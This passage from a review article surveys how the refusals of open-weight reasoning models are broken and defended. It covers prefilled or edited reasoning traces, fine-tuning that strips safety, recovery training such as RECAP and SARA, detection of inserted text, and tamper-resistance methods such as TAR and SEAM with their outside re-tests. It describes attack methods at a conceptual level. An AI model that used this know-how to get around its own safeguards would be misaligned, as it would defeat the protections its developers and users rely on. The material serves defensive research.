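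Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, tested the masking idea more directly. In two distilled DeepSeek models, they disabled the neurons most active in reasoning but not in safe replies, and the models gave far fewer harmful answers. Disabling a random 20% of neurons had no such effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to imitate the pruned model's internal state on harmful requests. On one standard test, this cut harmful answers in four models from 23–45% to at most 1%, and mathematics scores dropped by no more than two percentage points. In two 32-billion-weight models, harmful answers fell from 23% and 27% to 2% and 3%.

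Li and colleagues chose their pruning settings partly by performance on that same test, so the figures may overstate how well the method works. Comparisons between a chat model and its reasoning version can also mislead. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that different branches of the OLMo 3 family had different training data and goals, so the reasoning training may not have caused a gap in safety between them. Still, three teams using different methods found signs of refusal in models that no longer refused, and masking explains this better than erasure.

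This helps developers, who can restore refusal before release with little effort, but it is much less informative about attackers. The models that Yong and Bach studied recognised harmful requests almost perfectly and complied with most of them anyway, so recognition doesn't guarantee refusal. And if a thousand harmless examples can mask refusal by accident, an attacker should be able to mask it deliberately without much difficulty. That is a problem for any safeguard that has to survive changes to the weights.

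### When someone else writes the trace

A model might still recover at the last moment. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this by starting the traces of five models with text designed to lead them towards compliance. They then judged the rest of the trace and the final answer separately. These are the results for three of the models on a standard set of 313 harmful requests:

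| Model | Safe traces, normal | Safe traces, prefilled | Safe answers, normal | Safe answers, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 89% | 52% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen3-8B | 91% | 53% | 99% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 98% | 100% | 99% |

The prefilled text affected the reasoning much more than the answers. Gemma4-8B followed it in nearly half of its traces but still gave a safe answer almost every time. Zhou and colleagues found that activations in three of the models, including gpt-oss-20b, separated harmful from harmless requests more sharply at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace, which is a plausible cause of this difference. The separation may be sharper at the answer because reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer.

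This last check is the best evidence that refusal can survive a corrupted trace, but the results are uneven. On a second set of requests, safe answers fell from 80% to 61% for the distilled Qwen3-8B and from 91% to 83% for gpt-oss-20b. The figures also cover only the text that Zhou and colleagues used, and an attacker can keep trying others. Reblitz-Richardson gave gpt-oss-20b reasoning that argued for a different verdict, which reversed 6 of 10 previously consistent refusals, and 5 of the same 10 in a repeat. The same method made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests tested. The samples are tiny, but even five reversals in ten show that refusal can fall below the near-perfect score in the table.

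A trace can therefore support refusal as long as the model writes it. It helps against people who can only send prompts, and it gives some resistance to an attacker who changes the activations but leaves the text alone. It gives no protection against an attacker who writes the trace himself, because the model can't reliably tell his words from its own. The model can then refuse only by going against the trace when it answers, and developers can try to make that more likely by training against bad traces.

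Most of these experiments used models with between 7 and 20 billion weights, and none of the detailed ones used a model with more than 32 billion. Current open-weight models can be far larger. The 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) include GLM 5.2, with 744 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently, but they cite earlier work in which size alone did not make refusal reliable.

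Training may matter more than size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion weights against many kinds of attack. The three safest were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, and an 80-billion-weight Qwen reasoning model. The refusals of gpt-oss-20b also held up best in Zhou and colleagues' tests, and of the four models Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, it was the only one with documented training in how to reason about safety. Nobody has yet run these trace experiments on a trillion-weight model with the same kind of training.

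## Training a model to resist reasoning it did not write

Developers can try to train a model either to abandon dangerous reasoning no matter who wrote it (recovery) or to recognize that the reasoning came from someone else (detection). Both methods aim to make refusal likely under p(answer | prompt, trace, weights), even when an attacker has written the trace to favor compliance.

### Rewarding recovery

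Models tend to follow whatever reasoning they find in their trace. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several open models continue reasoning that another model had begun. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered 68% of harmful requests safely on its own, but only 48% when the least safe model in its family had begun the reasoning. When the safest model in the family had begun it, the smallest model's share of safe answers rose from 14% to 51%.

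The researchers blame the way reinforcement learning usually works. Each attempt starts from an empty trace and earns a reward for its final answer, so a model gets little practice with reasoning that has already gone wrong. Their method, RECAP, which they first published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, provides that practice:

1. Before training starts, other models write flawed reasoning for half of the safety prompts. It is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones.
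2. The model being trained gets a prompt with this reasoning already in its trace. It writes 16 continuations, each with more reasoning and an answer.
3. Separate models score only the answers. Safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones earn high rewards.
4. Training makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely. It skips the inserted text, so the model doesn't learn to write flawed reasoning itself.

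The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations override the flawed reasoning and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 follow it and receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each recovery has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 had failed, their rewards would be identical, leaving no differences to learn from, so the method discards such groups.

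This works only if the inserted reasoning is flawed. When the team inserted safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning, because it could earn the reward by following the inserted text. Inserting flawed reasoning into every safety prompt also made the model less safe than inserting it into half of them, probably because the model never practised starting a safe trace on its own.

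Peng and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests with flawed reasoning inserted | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
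| Safe answers to jailbreak prompts | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning almost eliminated unsafe answers to plain requests, but the model remained much less safe when someone else had started its reasoning trace. RECAP nearly eliminated that difference without making the model worse at mathematics or quicker to refuse harmless requests. The 14-billion-weight model improved similarly, from 49% to 98% safe on requests with flawed reasoning inserted. An automatic judge produced most of these scores, but three people who rated a sample of 250 answers found a similar advantage for RECAP, with 93% safe compared with 82% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

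On jailbreak prompts with no inserted reasoning, the trained model also questioned its own reasoning in 74% of traces, compared with 44% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the team inserted flawed reasoning, more than two-thirds of the model's first objections came after the first quarter of its own continuation, so it was not just reacting to the point where the inserted text ended.

### Repeated interference and cost

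An attacker with the weights can interfere as often as he likes. Peng and colleagues tested this by inserting flawed reasoning, letting the 8-billion-weight model respond, and then inserting more, for up to three rounds. The share of safe answers fell from 98.7% to 97.4%, as unsafe answers rose from 4 to 8 out of 313. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share fell from 79% to 70%. In a harsher test, the team replaced the entire trace, so the model had to go straight to its answer. The two RECAP models still answered safely 98% and 96% of the time, against 70% and 73% for the comparison models. A model can therefore still give a safe final answer after a bad trace, provided that training has prepared it for such traces.

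The results were weaker for prompt attacks that RECAP's training had not included. When the team used the model's weights to optimise text in the prompt, 88% of answers were safe. The figure was between 79% and 85% for requests disguised as programming tasks.

RECAP adds little to the cost of training. The team used 32 A100 graphics processors for the smaller model and 64 for the larger, and went through the 5,000 prompts once. A developer that uses reinforcement learning already needs such hardware. RECAP adds the step of generating flawed reasoning, which developers can do once and reuse for other models. The trained 14-billion-weight model also used about as many tokens per response as one with ordinary training, so it costs about the same to run.

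### Reasoning that looks harmless

Most of the inserted reasoning in these tests came from a small, poorly aligned model, and it was easy to recognise where that reasoning was heading. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that a fixed stock of such text covers only a small part of what can go wrong. In their method, a second model checks the trace during training and marks the point where it becomes unsafe. The training software cuts the trace there, stores it and later has the model restart from that point, with a reward for reaching a safe answer. As the model improves, newer failures replace the oldest ones in the store, so it keeps training on roughly the mistakes it currently makes.

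Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with their own rerun of RECAP. On one set of jailbreak prompts, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 56% of the time before training, 80% after RECAP, 83% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 95% after Self-ReSET. RECAP therefore showed no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning in this test.

The team also tried inserted reasoning whose harmful purpose was hard to spot, which is the kind an attacker would naturally choose. Before training, two distilled DeepSeek models never recovered from it. After RECAP, they recovered in 2% and 10.5% of cases, and after Self-ReSET in 23.5% and 37%. Zhou and colleagues tried the same type of attack on two other models, which gave safe answers in 50% and 56% of cases after RECAP. Their own method, SARA, did about as well, at 52% and 56%. The two sets of figures come from different models and can't be compared directly,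 but in both, the best-trained models failed far more often than the 98.7% in the table would suggest.

SARA addresses a different weakness of RECAP, which rewards the answer and ignores the quality of the reasoning. For harmful requests, SARA's reward is

½ × (safety of the trace) × (1 − k/N) + ½ × (safety of the answer)

where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is how many come before the first one that recognises the harm and acts on it. If that happens in the third sentence of 20, k is 2 and the bracket is 0.9. If it never happens, the trace earns nothing.

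Zhou and colleagues applied both methods to DeepSeek's distilled Qwen3-8B and inserted harmful reasoning. RECAP produced safe answers 99.4% of the time, which confirms Peng and colleagues' main result, but only 57.8% of its traces were safe. SARA produced more safe traces (75.1%) but slightly fewer safe answers (97.4%).

On a hosted service that hides the reasoning trace, the answer matters most. A local user can read everything the model writes, so a refusal offers little protection if the trace before it contains the dangerous material. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found harmful reasoning followed by a refusal in several families of open-weight reasoning models. A trace that a judge labels unsafe may contain nothing useful to an attacker, but scores based only on answers overstate how well recovery works on the attacker's own machine.

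Some recovery methods don't change the model. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes SafeThink, in which a separate program monitors the reasoning trace and inserts a short correction when the reasoning becomes unsafe. SafeThink cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 63% to 6%. Like other safeguards outside the weights, it gives no protection if the person running the model leaves it out.

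### Can a model tell that someone else wrote its words?

A model that recognised inserted text in its reasoning could distrust it even if it looked harmless. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They wrote 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games, because a model might reject harmful text for its content without noticing that someone had inserted it. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply, and asked the model whether all the words attributed to it were its own.

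They scored the replies by balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of altered texts flagged) + ½ × (share of unaltered texts accepted)

A model that always claims the text as its own gets 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the inserted reasoning contradicted its preference, with 67.6% accuracy. It flagged 35% of the altered texts and none of the unaltered ones. Its accuracy was lower for the other two kinds of insertion, with a low of 55%.

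Of the eight models, only three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash did better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing. The best result partly reflects the test's design. Some hosted models don't accept inserted reasoning, so the researchers placed it in the visible answer instead, and 97% of Opus's correct flags for this kind of insertion cited the unusual format. But Opus caught 95% of altered reasoning when asked in the most effective way the researchers found, so results from the standard question understate what it can do.

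Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoided the formatting problem in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* by using four large open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that accept changes to their real traces. The models solved science and mathematics problems, and the team altered half of the traces. Even when warned that a trace might have been altered, the models mostly detected changes only slightly better than chance. They often failed to notice that the second half of a trace had been deleted. Without the warning, their accuracy was no better than guessing. They were also about as good at spotting changes to another model's trace as to their own, which suggests that they notice odd reasoning rather than reasoning they didn't write.

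### Does noticing change what a model does?

Detecting inserted text protects a model's refusal only if the model acts on what it detects. Wang and colleagues also recorded whether each model returned to its original preference despite the insertion. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detecting the insertion and returning to the original preference was only 0.08. When the researchers wrote the start of Opus's answer, Opus flagged the text but still continued in the direction it had set in 28% of cases.

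Noticing the tampering and resisting it were more closely linked when the researchers altered Opus's reasoning. Opus went back to its own preference in about two-thirds of the cases it flagged and about two-fifths of those it didn't. This doesn't prove that noticing caused the change, because the researchers asked about tampering only after the model had finished. A model that had already changed direction could take the contradiction in its reasoning as a sign of tampering.

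A warning had a clearer effect. When a system message told Opus that someone might have inserted text, it went back to its own preference 17 to 45 percentage points more often, depending on the kind of insertion. False alarms also rose, in one condition from 1% to 12%. But a local user writes the system message and has no reason to include the warning. When researchers simply asked models to continue an altered conversation, without a warning, the models almost never objected, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

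In all eight models, the best predictor of resistance was whether the inserted text contradicted the model's preference. For the Claude models, detection depended more on writing style. These results favour recovery as a defence, because a model with a firm enough disposition to refuse can do so without identifying who wrote the trace.

### Recognition below the level of speech

In May 2026, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, reported that models do respond to their own text differently, even when nobody asks them about it. They measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

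entropy = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and p is each token's probability. It is zero when the model is certain. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text, which is about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

Web text differs from chat replies in many ways, so in another test five models read one another's replies to the same 20 prompts. Every model was most certain when reading its own replies. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and strongest at about 70 billion. It appeared only after developers had trained a model to act as an assistant.

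Llama could also report when someone else had written the start of its answer. In five subject areas chosen because short insertions reliably triggered such a report, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the model's internal record of the user's prompt was replaced with one that fitted the inserted text, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model seems to reach its verdict by comparing the inserted text with what it had planned to write. This comparison did not use the internal surprise signal that affects entropy.

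This work and that of Wang and colleagues both separate what a model reports from how it behaves. Their results on open-weight models differ, with Llama reporting insertions that Gemma, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 missed. Differences between the tests may explain this, since Llama had advance notice that it would have to report, and the inserted text fixed a topic it might not have produced on its own. Napa and colleagues found no advantage for a model's own traces, but they measured explicit reports, and a model could be more certain about its own text without being able to report it.

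Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that developers could use a model's sensitivity to inserted text to defend against prefilling, but they did not test such a defence. Their experiment also shows that this would be difficult with open weights, because anyone who can change a model's activations can suppress the model's reports of inserted text, as they did.

### Protecting the trace from outside

A hosted service doesn't need the model to recognise its own reasoning, because the company can store that reasoning or verify it cryptographically. Hiding the raw trace, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, prevents customers from editing it precisely, but doesn't by itself stop them from sending invented reasoning.

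A signature, which Anthropic's service also uses, can stop that. In the simplest scheme of this kind, the service uses a secret key to calculate a short tag:

tag = f(key, trace)

When the trace comes back, the service recalculates its tag. If someone has changed a word, the tags won't match, and they can't calculate a matching one without the key. The service can also include the prompt in the calculation, which stops a customer from attaching genuine reasoning to a different request.

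A customer might still write the start of the visible answer, so some services reject prefills altogether. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 accepted prefills. According to Napa and colleagues, the services for the leading proprietary models don't accept prefilled reasoning. DeepSeek's official service, however, lets customers edit the reasoning of its V4 Flash model, according to *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026).

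None of this works for a downloaded model. The signature check is a line of code that controls whether the trace reaches the model, and whoever runs the code can delete that line. They don't have to forge a signature, because the model computes its answer from only the prompt and the trace.

Even if the user couldn't remove the check, he might still be able to get his own text signed. A model that works offline has to write new reasoning on the user's machine, so the program that signs the reasoning must run there too. If the user can reach the signing key, he can sign his own text, and if he can only choose what the program receives, he can have it sign his text for him. To prevent both, the developer would have to put the model, the key and the signing program together inside hardware that the user can't open, which amounts to the sealed box considered earlier.

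### When the attacker also changes the weights

Recovery and detection are learned behaviours stored in the same weights as refusal, and the attacker can train those weights further. *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 paper on safety training, treats attacks that leave the weights fixed and attacks that fine-tune them as separate levels of threat. The tests of repeated interference and full replacement belong to the easier level because they change only text. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) cites evidence that a very small set of harmful examples can remove safety behaviour. One pass through 5,000 prompts was enough to teach a model to recover, and there is no obvious reason why undoing that training should take more.

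An attacker who has fine-tuned away a model's refusals may not need to touch its reasoning trace. If some refusals survive, he can also tamper with the trace, and the model then has to recover from bad reasoning with weights that fine-tuning has already damaged. So these defences can stop an attacker who only interferes with the trace, at least by cruder methods, but they give no assurance against one who also fine-tunes.

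Defenders can reply that forcing an attacker to fine-tune still has some value. Fine-tuning takes more skill and hardware than editing text, and may damage the model's reasoning. These could be serious obstacles for a person working alone on a very large model, but they matter much less once someone else has shared a fine-tuned version.

It is unknown how much harder recovery training makes an attack. No one appears to have published a measurement of trace interference combined with fine-tuning on a model trained to recover. Researchers could take two copies of a model, one with recovery training and one with ordinary safety training, fine-tune both by the same amount, insert the same flawed reasoning, and measure refusal and general ability. If the recovery-trained copy needed many more examples before it stopped refusing, or lost more of its ability to reason, the training would have made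 the attack harder. If both copies stopped refusing after the same amount of fine-tuning, the training would protect only against attackers who do not change the weights.

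## Training refusal to survive fine-tuning

Recovery training prepares a model for bad text in its reasoning trace, but an attacker can still fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Several research teams have tried to prevent this by training a model in advance so that later fine-tuning either fails to remove refusal or ruins the model. These defences looked promising in the teams' own tests, but nearly all of them failed when other researchers searched harder for attacks.

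### Why refusal is easy to lose

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. The training software runs the model on a batch of examples and measures its error, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. The loss depends only on the examples in the batch, so if none of them pairs a harmful request with a refusal, it does not penalize a change that happens to weaken refusal.

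An attacker can also choose examples that reward compliance, and he needs very few. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, broke the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone even state-of-the-art safety training.

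Fine-tuning on harmless examples can accidentally have the same effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned models (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 54 to 84% after full fine-tuning on general instructions and answers.

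Mathematics problems and medical exam questions did much less damage than general instructions, but they were not reliably safe. Training one model, OLMo-2-13B, on mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed, which sets such things as the order of the examples, changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

### Recognising a request without refusing it

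A model that refuses less may no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart and comply anyway. The refusal rate looks the same in both cases. To find out which is happening, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

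At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranked them correctly more than 99.8% of the time in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the model starts its answer. The team measured how far apart the two kinds of request were at each point:

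separation = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation

Just before the answer, models that had kept their refusals retained a median of 87% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 38% for models whose refusals had weakened. The separation shrank because the harmful requests drifted towards the harmless ones, which stayed in place. The requests that a model went on to answer had drifted furthest. In a subset of runs that ended with weakened refusal, half of the separation was gone after 25 of the 200 training steps, when compliance had made less than half of its eventual rise.

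This fits the earlier evidence that training for reasoning masks refusal and leaves recognition in place. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can use this, because a monitor that reads the model's activations at the end of the request should keep working. For open weights, it means that a defence has to protect the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, since recognition survives without a defence.

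Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the loss of refusal. The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may differ in style. The probe was less accurate on requests from other sources, even in the original models. On those requests, the models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer, so the pattern was still present but less clear.

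### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training makes the released weights safe. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find weights that would still be safe after someone else had fine-tuned them. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and then repeats this cycle hundreds of times:

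1. The training software copies the current model and attacks the copy by fine-tuning it for up to 64 steps.
2. It measures how unsafe the copy has become, and averages this over several different attacks.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would have produced safer copies.
4. In the same update, it corrects for any loss of general ability.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

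λ₁ × E[harm(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × damage(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after an attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. The damage term is the model's error on harmless text plus the squared distance between its current activations and those it had before the cycle began. The two λs set the relative weights of resistance and ability.

Calculating the third step exactly would require tracing how each original weight affects every step of the attack. TAR avoids this by writing the attacked weights as θ plus a change and treating the change as fixed, so it can compute the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original. This only approximates the true effect, but it makes the method practical for a model with 8 billion weights.

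TAR's results depended heavily on how it measured harm. When the team tried the obvious choice, rewarding a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Rewarding high entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, on dangerous material worked better and held the simulated attacks back from beginning to end. For refusal, the team used a different loss, which rewards a model for preferring one answer to another.

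Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model, since he could then train his own. They originally reported that TAR withstood nearly all of 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. On multiple-choice questions about chemical security, where guessing scores 25%, the defended model averaged 27.6% after the attacks, compared with 47.8% for an undefended model. The defense also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects from 68% to 58%. The team acknowledged that TAR did not resist parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, but expected that later work could easily fix this.

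Those headline results concern dangerous knowledge. For refusal, the gain was small even in the team's own tests. Across five fine-tuning attacks, an average of 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

### SEAM: a model that breaks when attacked

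TAR is designed to make harmful training fail. Wang and colleagues propose SEAM, which lets the training proceed but is designed to make it destroy the model's usefulness.

An attacker's training follows the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, g_harm. Useful training follows a different gradient, g_use. When the attacker takes a small step of size η, the loss on useful examples changes by approximately

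−η × |g_harm| × |g_use| × cos(g_harm, g_use)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When it is positive, the attacker's step also makes the model slightly better at useful tasks. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible, because when it is negative the whole expression becomes positive, and every step towards compliance makes the model worse at those tasks.

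The full loss has two more terms:

unlearning + α × refusal + β × cos(g_harm, g_use)

The unlearning term pushes the model away from harmful answers, so the attacker needs more fine-tuning steps, and the trap can do more damage over those steps. The refusal term trains the model to decline harmful requests. It also stabilises the model, which scored close to guessing on general tests without this term.

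Lowering the cosine by gradient descent requires the gradient of a gradient. For a model with 7 billion weights, this would involve a table of about 50 billion billion numbers. Wang and colleagues instead shift the weights by a tiny amount, ε, recalculate both gradients and measure the change. They prove that the error of this shortcut shrinks in proportion to ε, but the proof doesn't cover how much work an attacker needs.

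In tests on Llama-2-7B, SEAM barely affected normal performance. The average score on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model still learned harmless tasks about as well as before. To see whether SEAM would work on unfamiliar material, the researchers trained it on half the categories in a collection of harmful requests and attacked it with the other half. Harmfulness here is an automatic classifier's score out of 100, and ability is the average on the general tests.

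| Strength of attack | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, ability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Mildest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Medium | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Under strong attacks, the undefended model became harmful and stayed capable, while the SEAM model lost about half of its general score and stopped giving informative answers. However, the mildest attack in the table narrowly succeeded by Wang and colleagues' own standard, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. This result is an exception to the dilemma they describe, in which a weak attack fails and a strong one ruins the model.

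The destruction is also less of a deterrent than it sounds. Wang and colleagues found a wrecked model extremely hard to repair, but the attacker can instead try a different attack on a fresh copy of the file he downloaded. He loses some computing time with each failure, so SEAM would have to defeat every attempt he is willing to make.

SEAM also depends on correctly predicting which gradient the attacker will follow. The team tried several adaptive attacks, including one that also trained on harmless tasks to preserve the model's ability, and reports that SEAM withstood them. They left for future work attacks that pursue one specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities, which an attacker with a definite purpose would want to do. They tested no model with more than 8 billion weights.

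### Other approaches

Most of the alternatives resemble one of these two methods or work on the model's internal representations, the patterns of activations that stand for what it is processing:

- Vaccine trains the model so that small disturbances to its representations don't dislodge its safety behavior, and T-Vaccine does this only in selected layers.
- Booster looks for weights from which harmful training makes little progress.
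- RepNoise pushes the representations of harmful material towards random noise.
- Representation Rerouting, also known as circuit breakers, disrupts the internal processes that produce harmful answers, and CRL extends it by training the model to contrast harmful with harmless representations.
- Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations during safety training so that it learns to behave well despite them.
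- ReFAT simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training.
- CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to collapse into repeating a fixed token afterwards.
- SDD makes high-quality answers less likely once harmful fine-tuning starts.
- Token Buncher applies the self-destructive idea to attackers who use reinforcement learning.

### Why the first tests misled people

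*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., December 2024) re-examined RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the developers' released model, code, data and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order.

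RepNoise and TAR can both fail without a new kind of attack. When fine-tuning was repeated with different random seeds, RepNoise failed in some runs, and randomness alone also defeated TAR. Other small changes had similar effects, such as using a different implementation of the same training procedure, slightly altering its settings, or changing the format of the questions in the final test.

A single run is therefore poor evidence that a defence is robust. If an attack breaks a defence in one run out of five, a developer who tests it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 99% chance of breaking it. For TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues' main table reports an average over attacks, which matters little to an attacker who needs only one success.

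The choice of test can also produce misleading results. Qi and colleagues found that a model's score on the multiple-choice questions used to evaluate TAR sometimes had no relation to whether the model had lost the knowledge being tested. They also found that some methods meant to remove information left it easy to recover.

They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence is supposed to withstand, as safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. A defence for open weights could honestly carry a similar label if someone had tested it properly within the stated limits.

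Qi and colleagues say that RepNoise and TAR may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that better versions may follow. But the discrepancy they found extends to other defences. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, while the best result they know of from an outside test is only several hundred steps. Defences that survived several rounds of fine-tuning tended to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

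### TamperBench

Researchers have since built common tests, so defences no longer have to be judged by the attacks their developers chose. The most thorough is *TamperBench*, in which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released with a defence built in: TAR, CRL, LAT, ReFAT and Representation Rerouting.

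They tested every model against nine tampering attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary customer might. Six train it on harmful examples, and one disturbs its internal representations while it runs. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings, using the results so far to choose each new one.

An attack counted only if the model stayed useful. Hossain and colleagues checked this with MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, and reported

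the highest harmfulness found, provided that score after ≥ 0.9 × score before

So a model that scored 0.45 before the attack had to score at least 0.405 afterwards. This condition excludes attacks that stop a model from refusing but also destroy much of its ability. When the search ignored the condition, one attack made Qwen3-8B agree to almost anything but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, which would make it of little use to an attacker. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and takes into account whether the model refuses and how specific and convincing its answer is.

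All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74 for each and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training a model as an assistant made no consistent difference. Qwen3 assistants were slightly harder to corrupt than their base models, but Llama assistants reached higher harmfulness than theirs, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

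Among the five defended models, CRL reduced the harm from accidental tampering, but its worst-case harm was 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered worst-case harm the most, by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. In 22% of its answers, it did not give the required letter. A grader that ignored this problem raised its score only to 0.24, so missing letters don't explain most of the loss.

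This makes the 0.12 hard to interpret. The harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, and a model that has lost much of its ability will give fewer of them. A second automatic judge rated TAR much more favourably, with an average harmfulness after malicious attacks of 0.41, against 0.76 without the defence. Even if that rating is right, few developers would release a model so badly damaged.

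A defence might work better than its released models suggest, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights each. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune barely changed the average harmfulness of two of the models after malicious attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 and still left them harmful after an attack.

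### Where tuned defences helped

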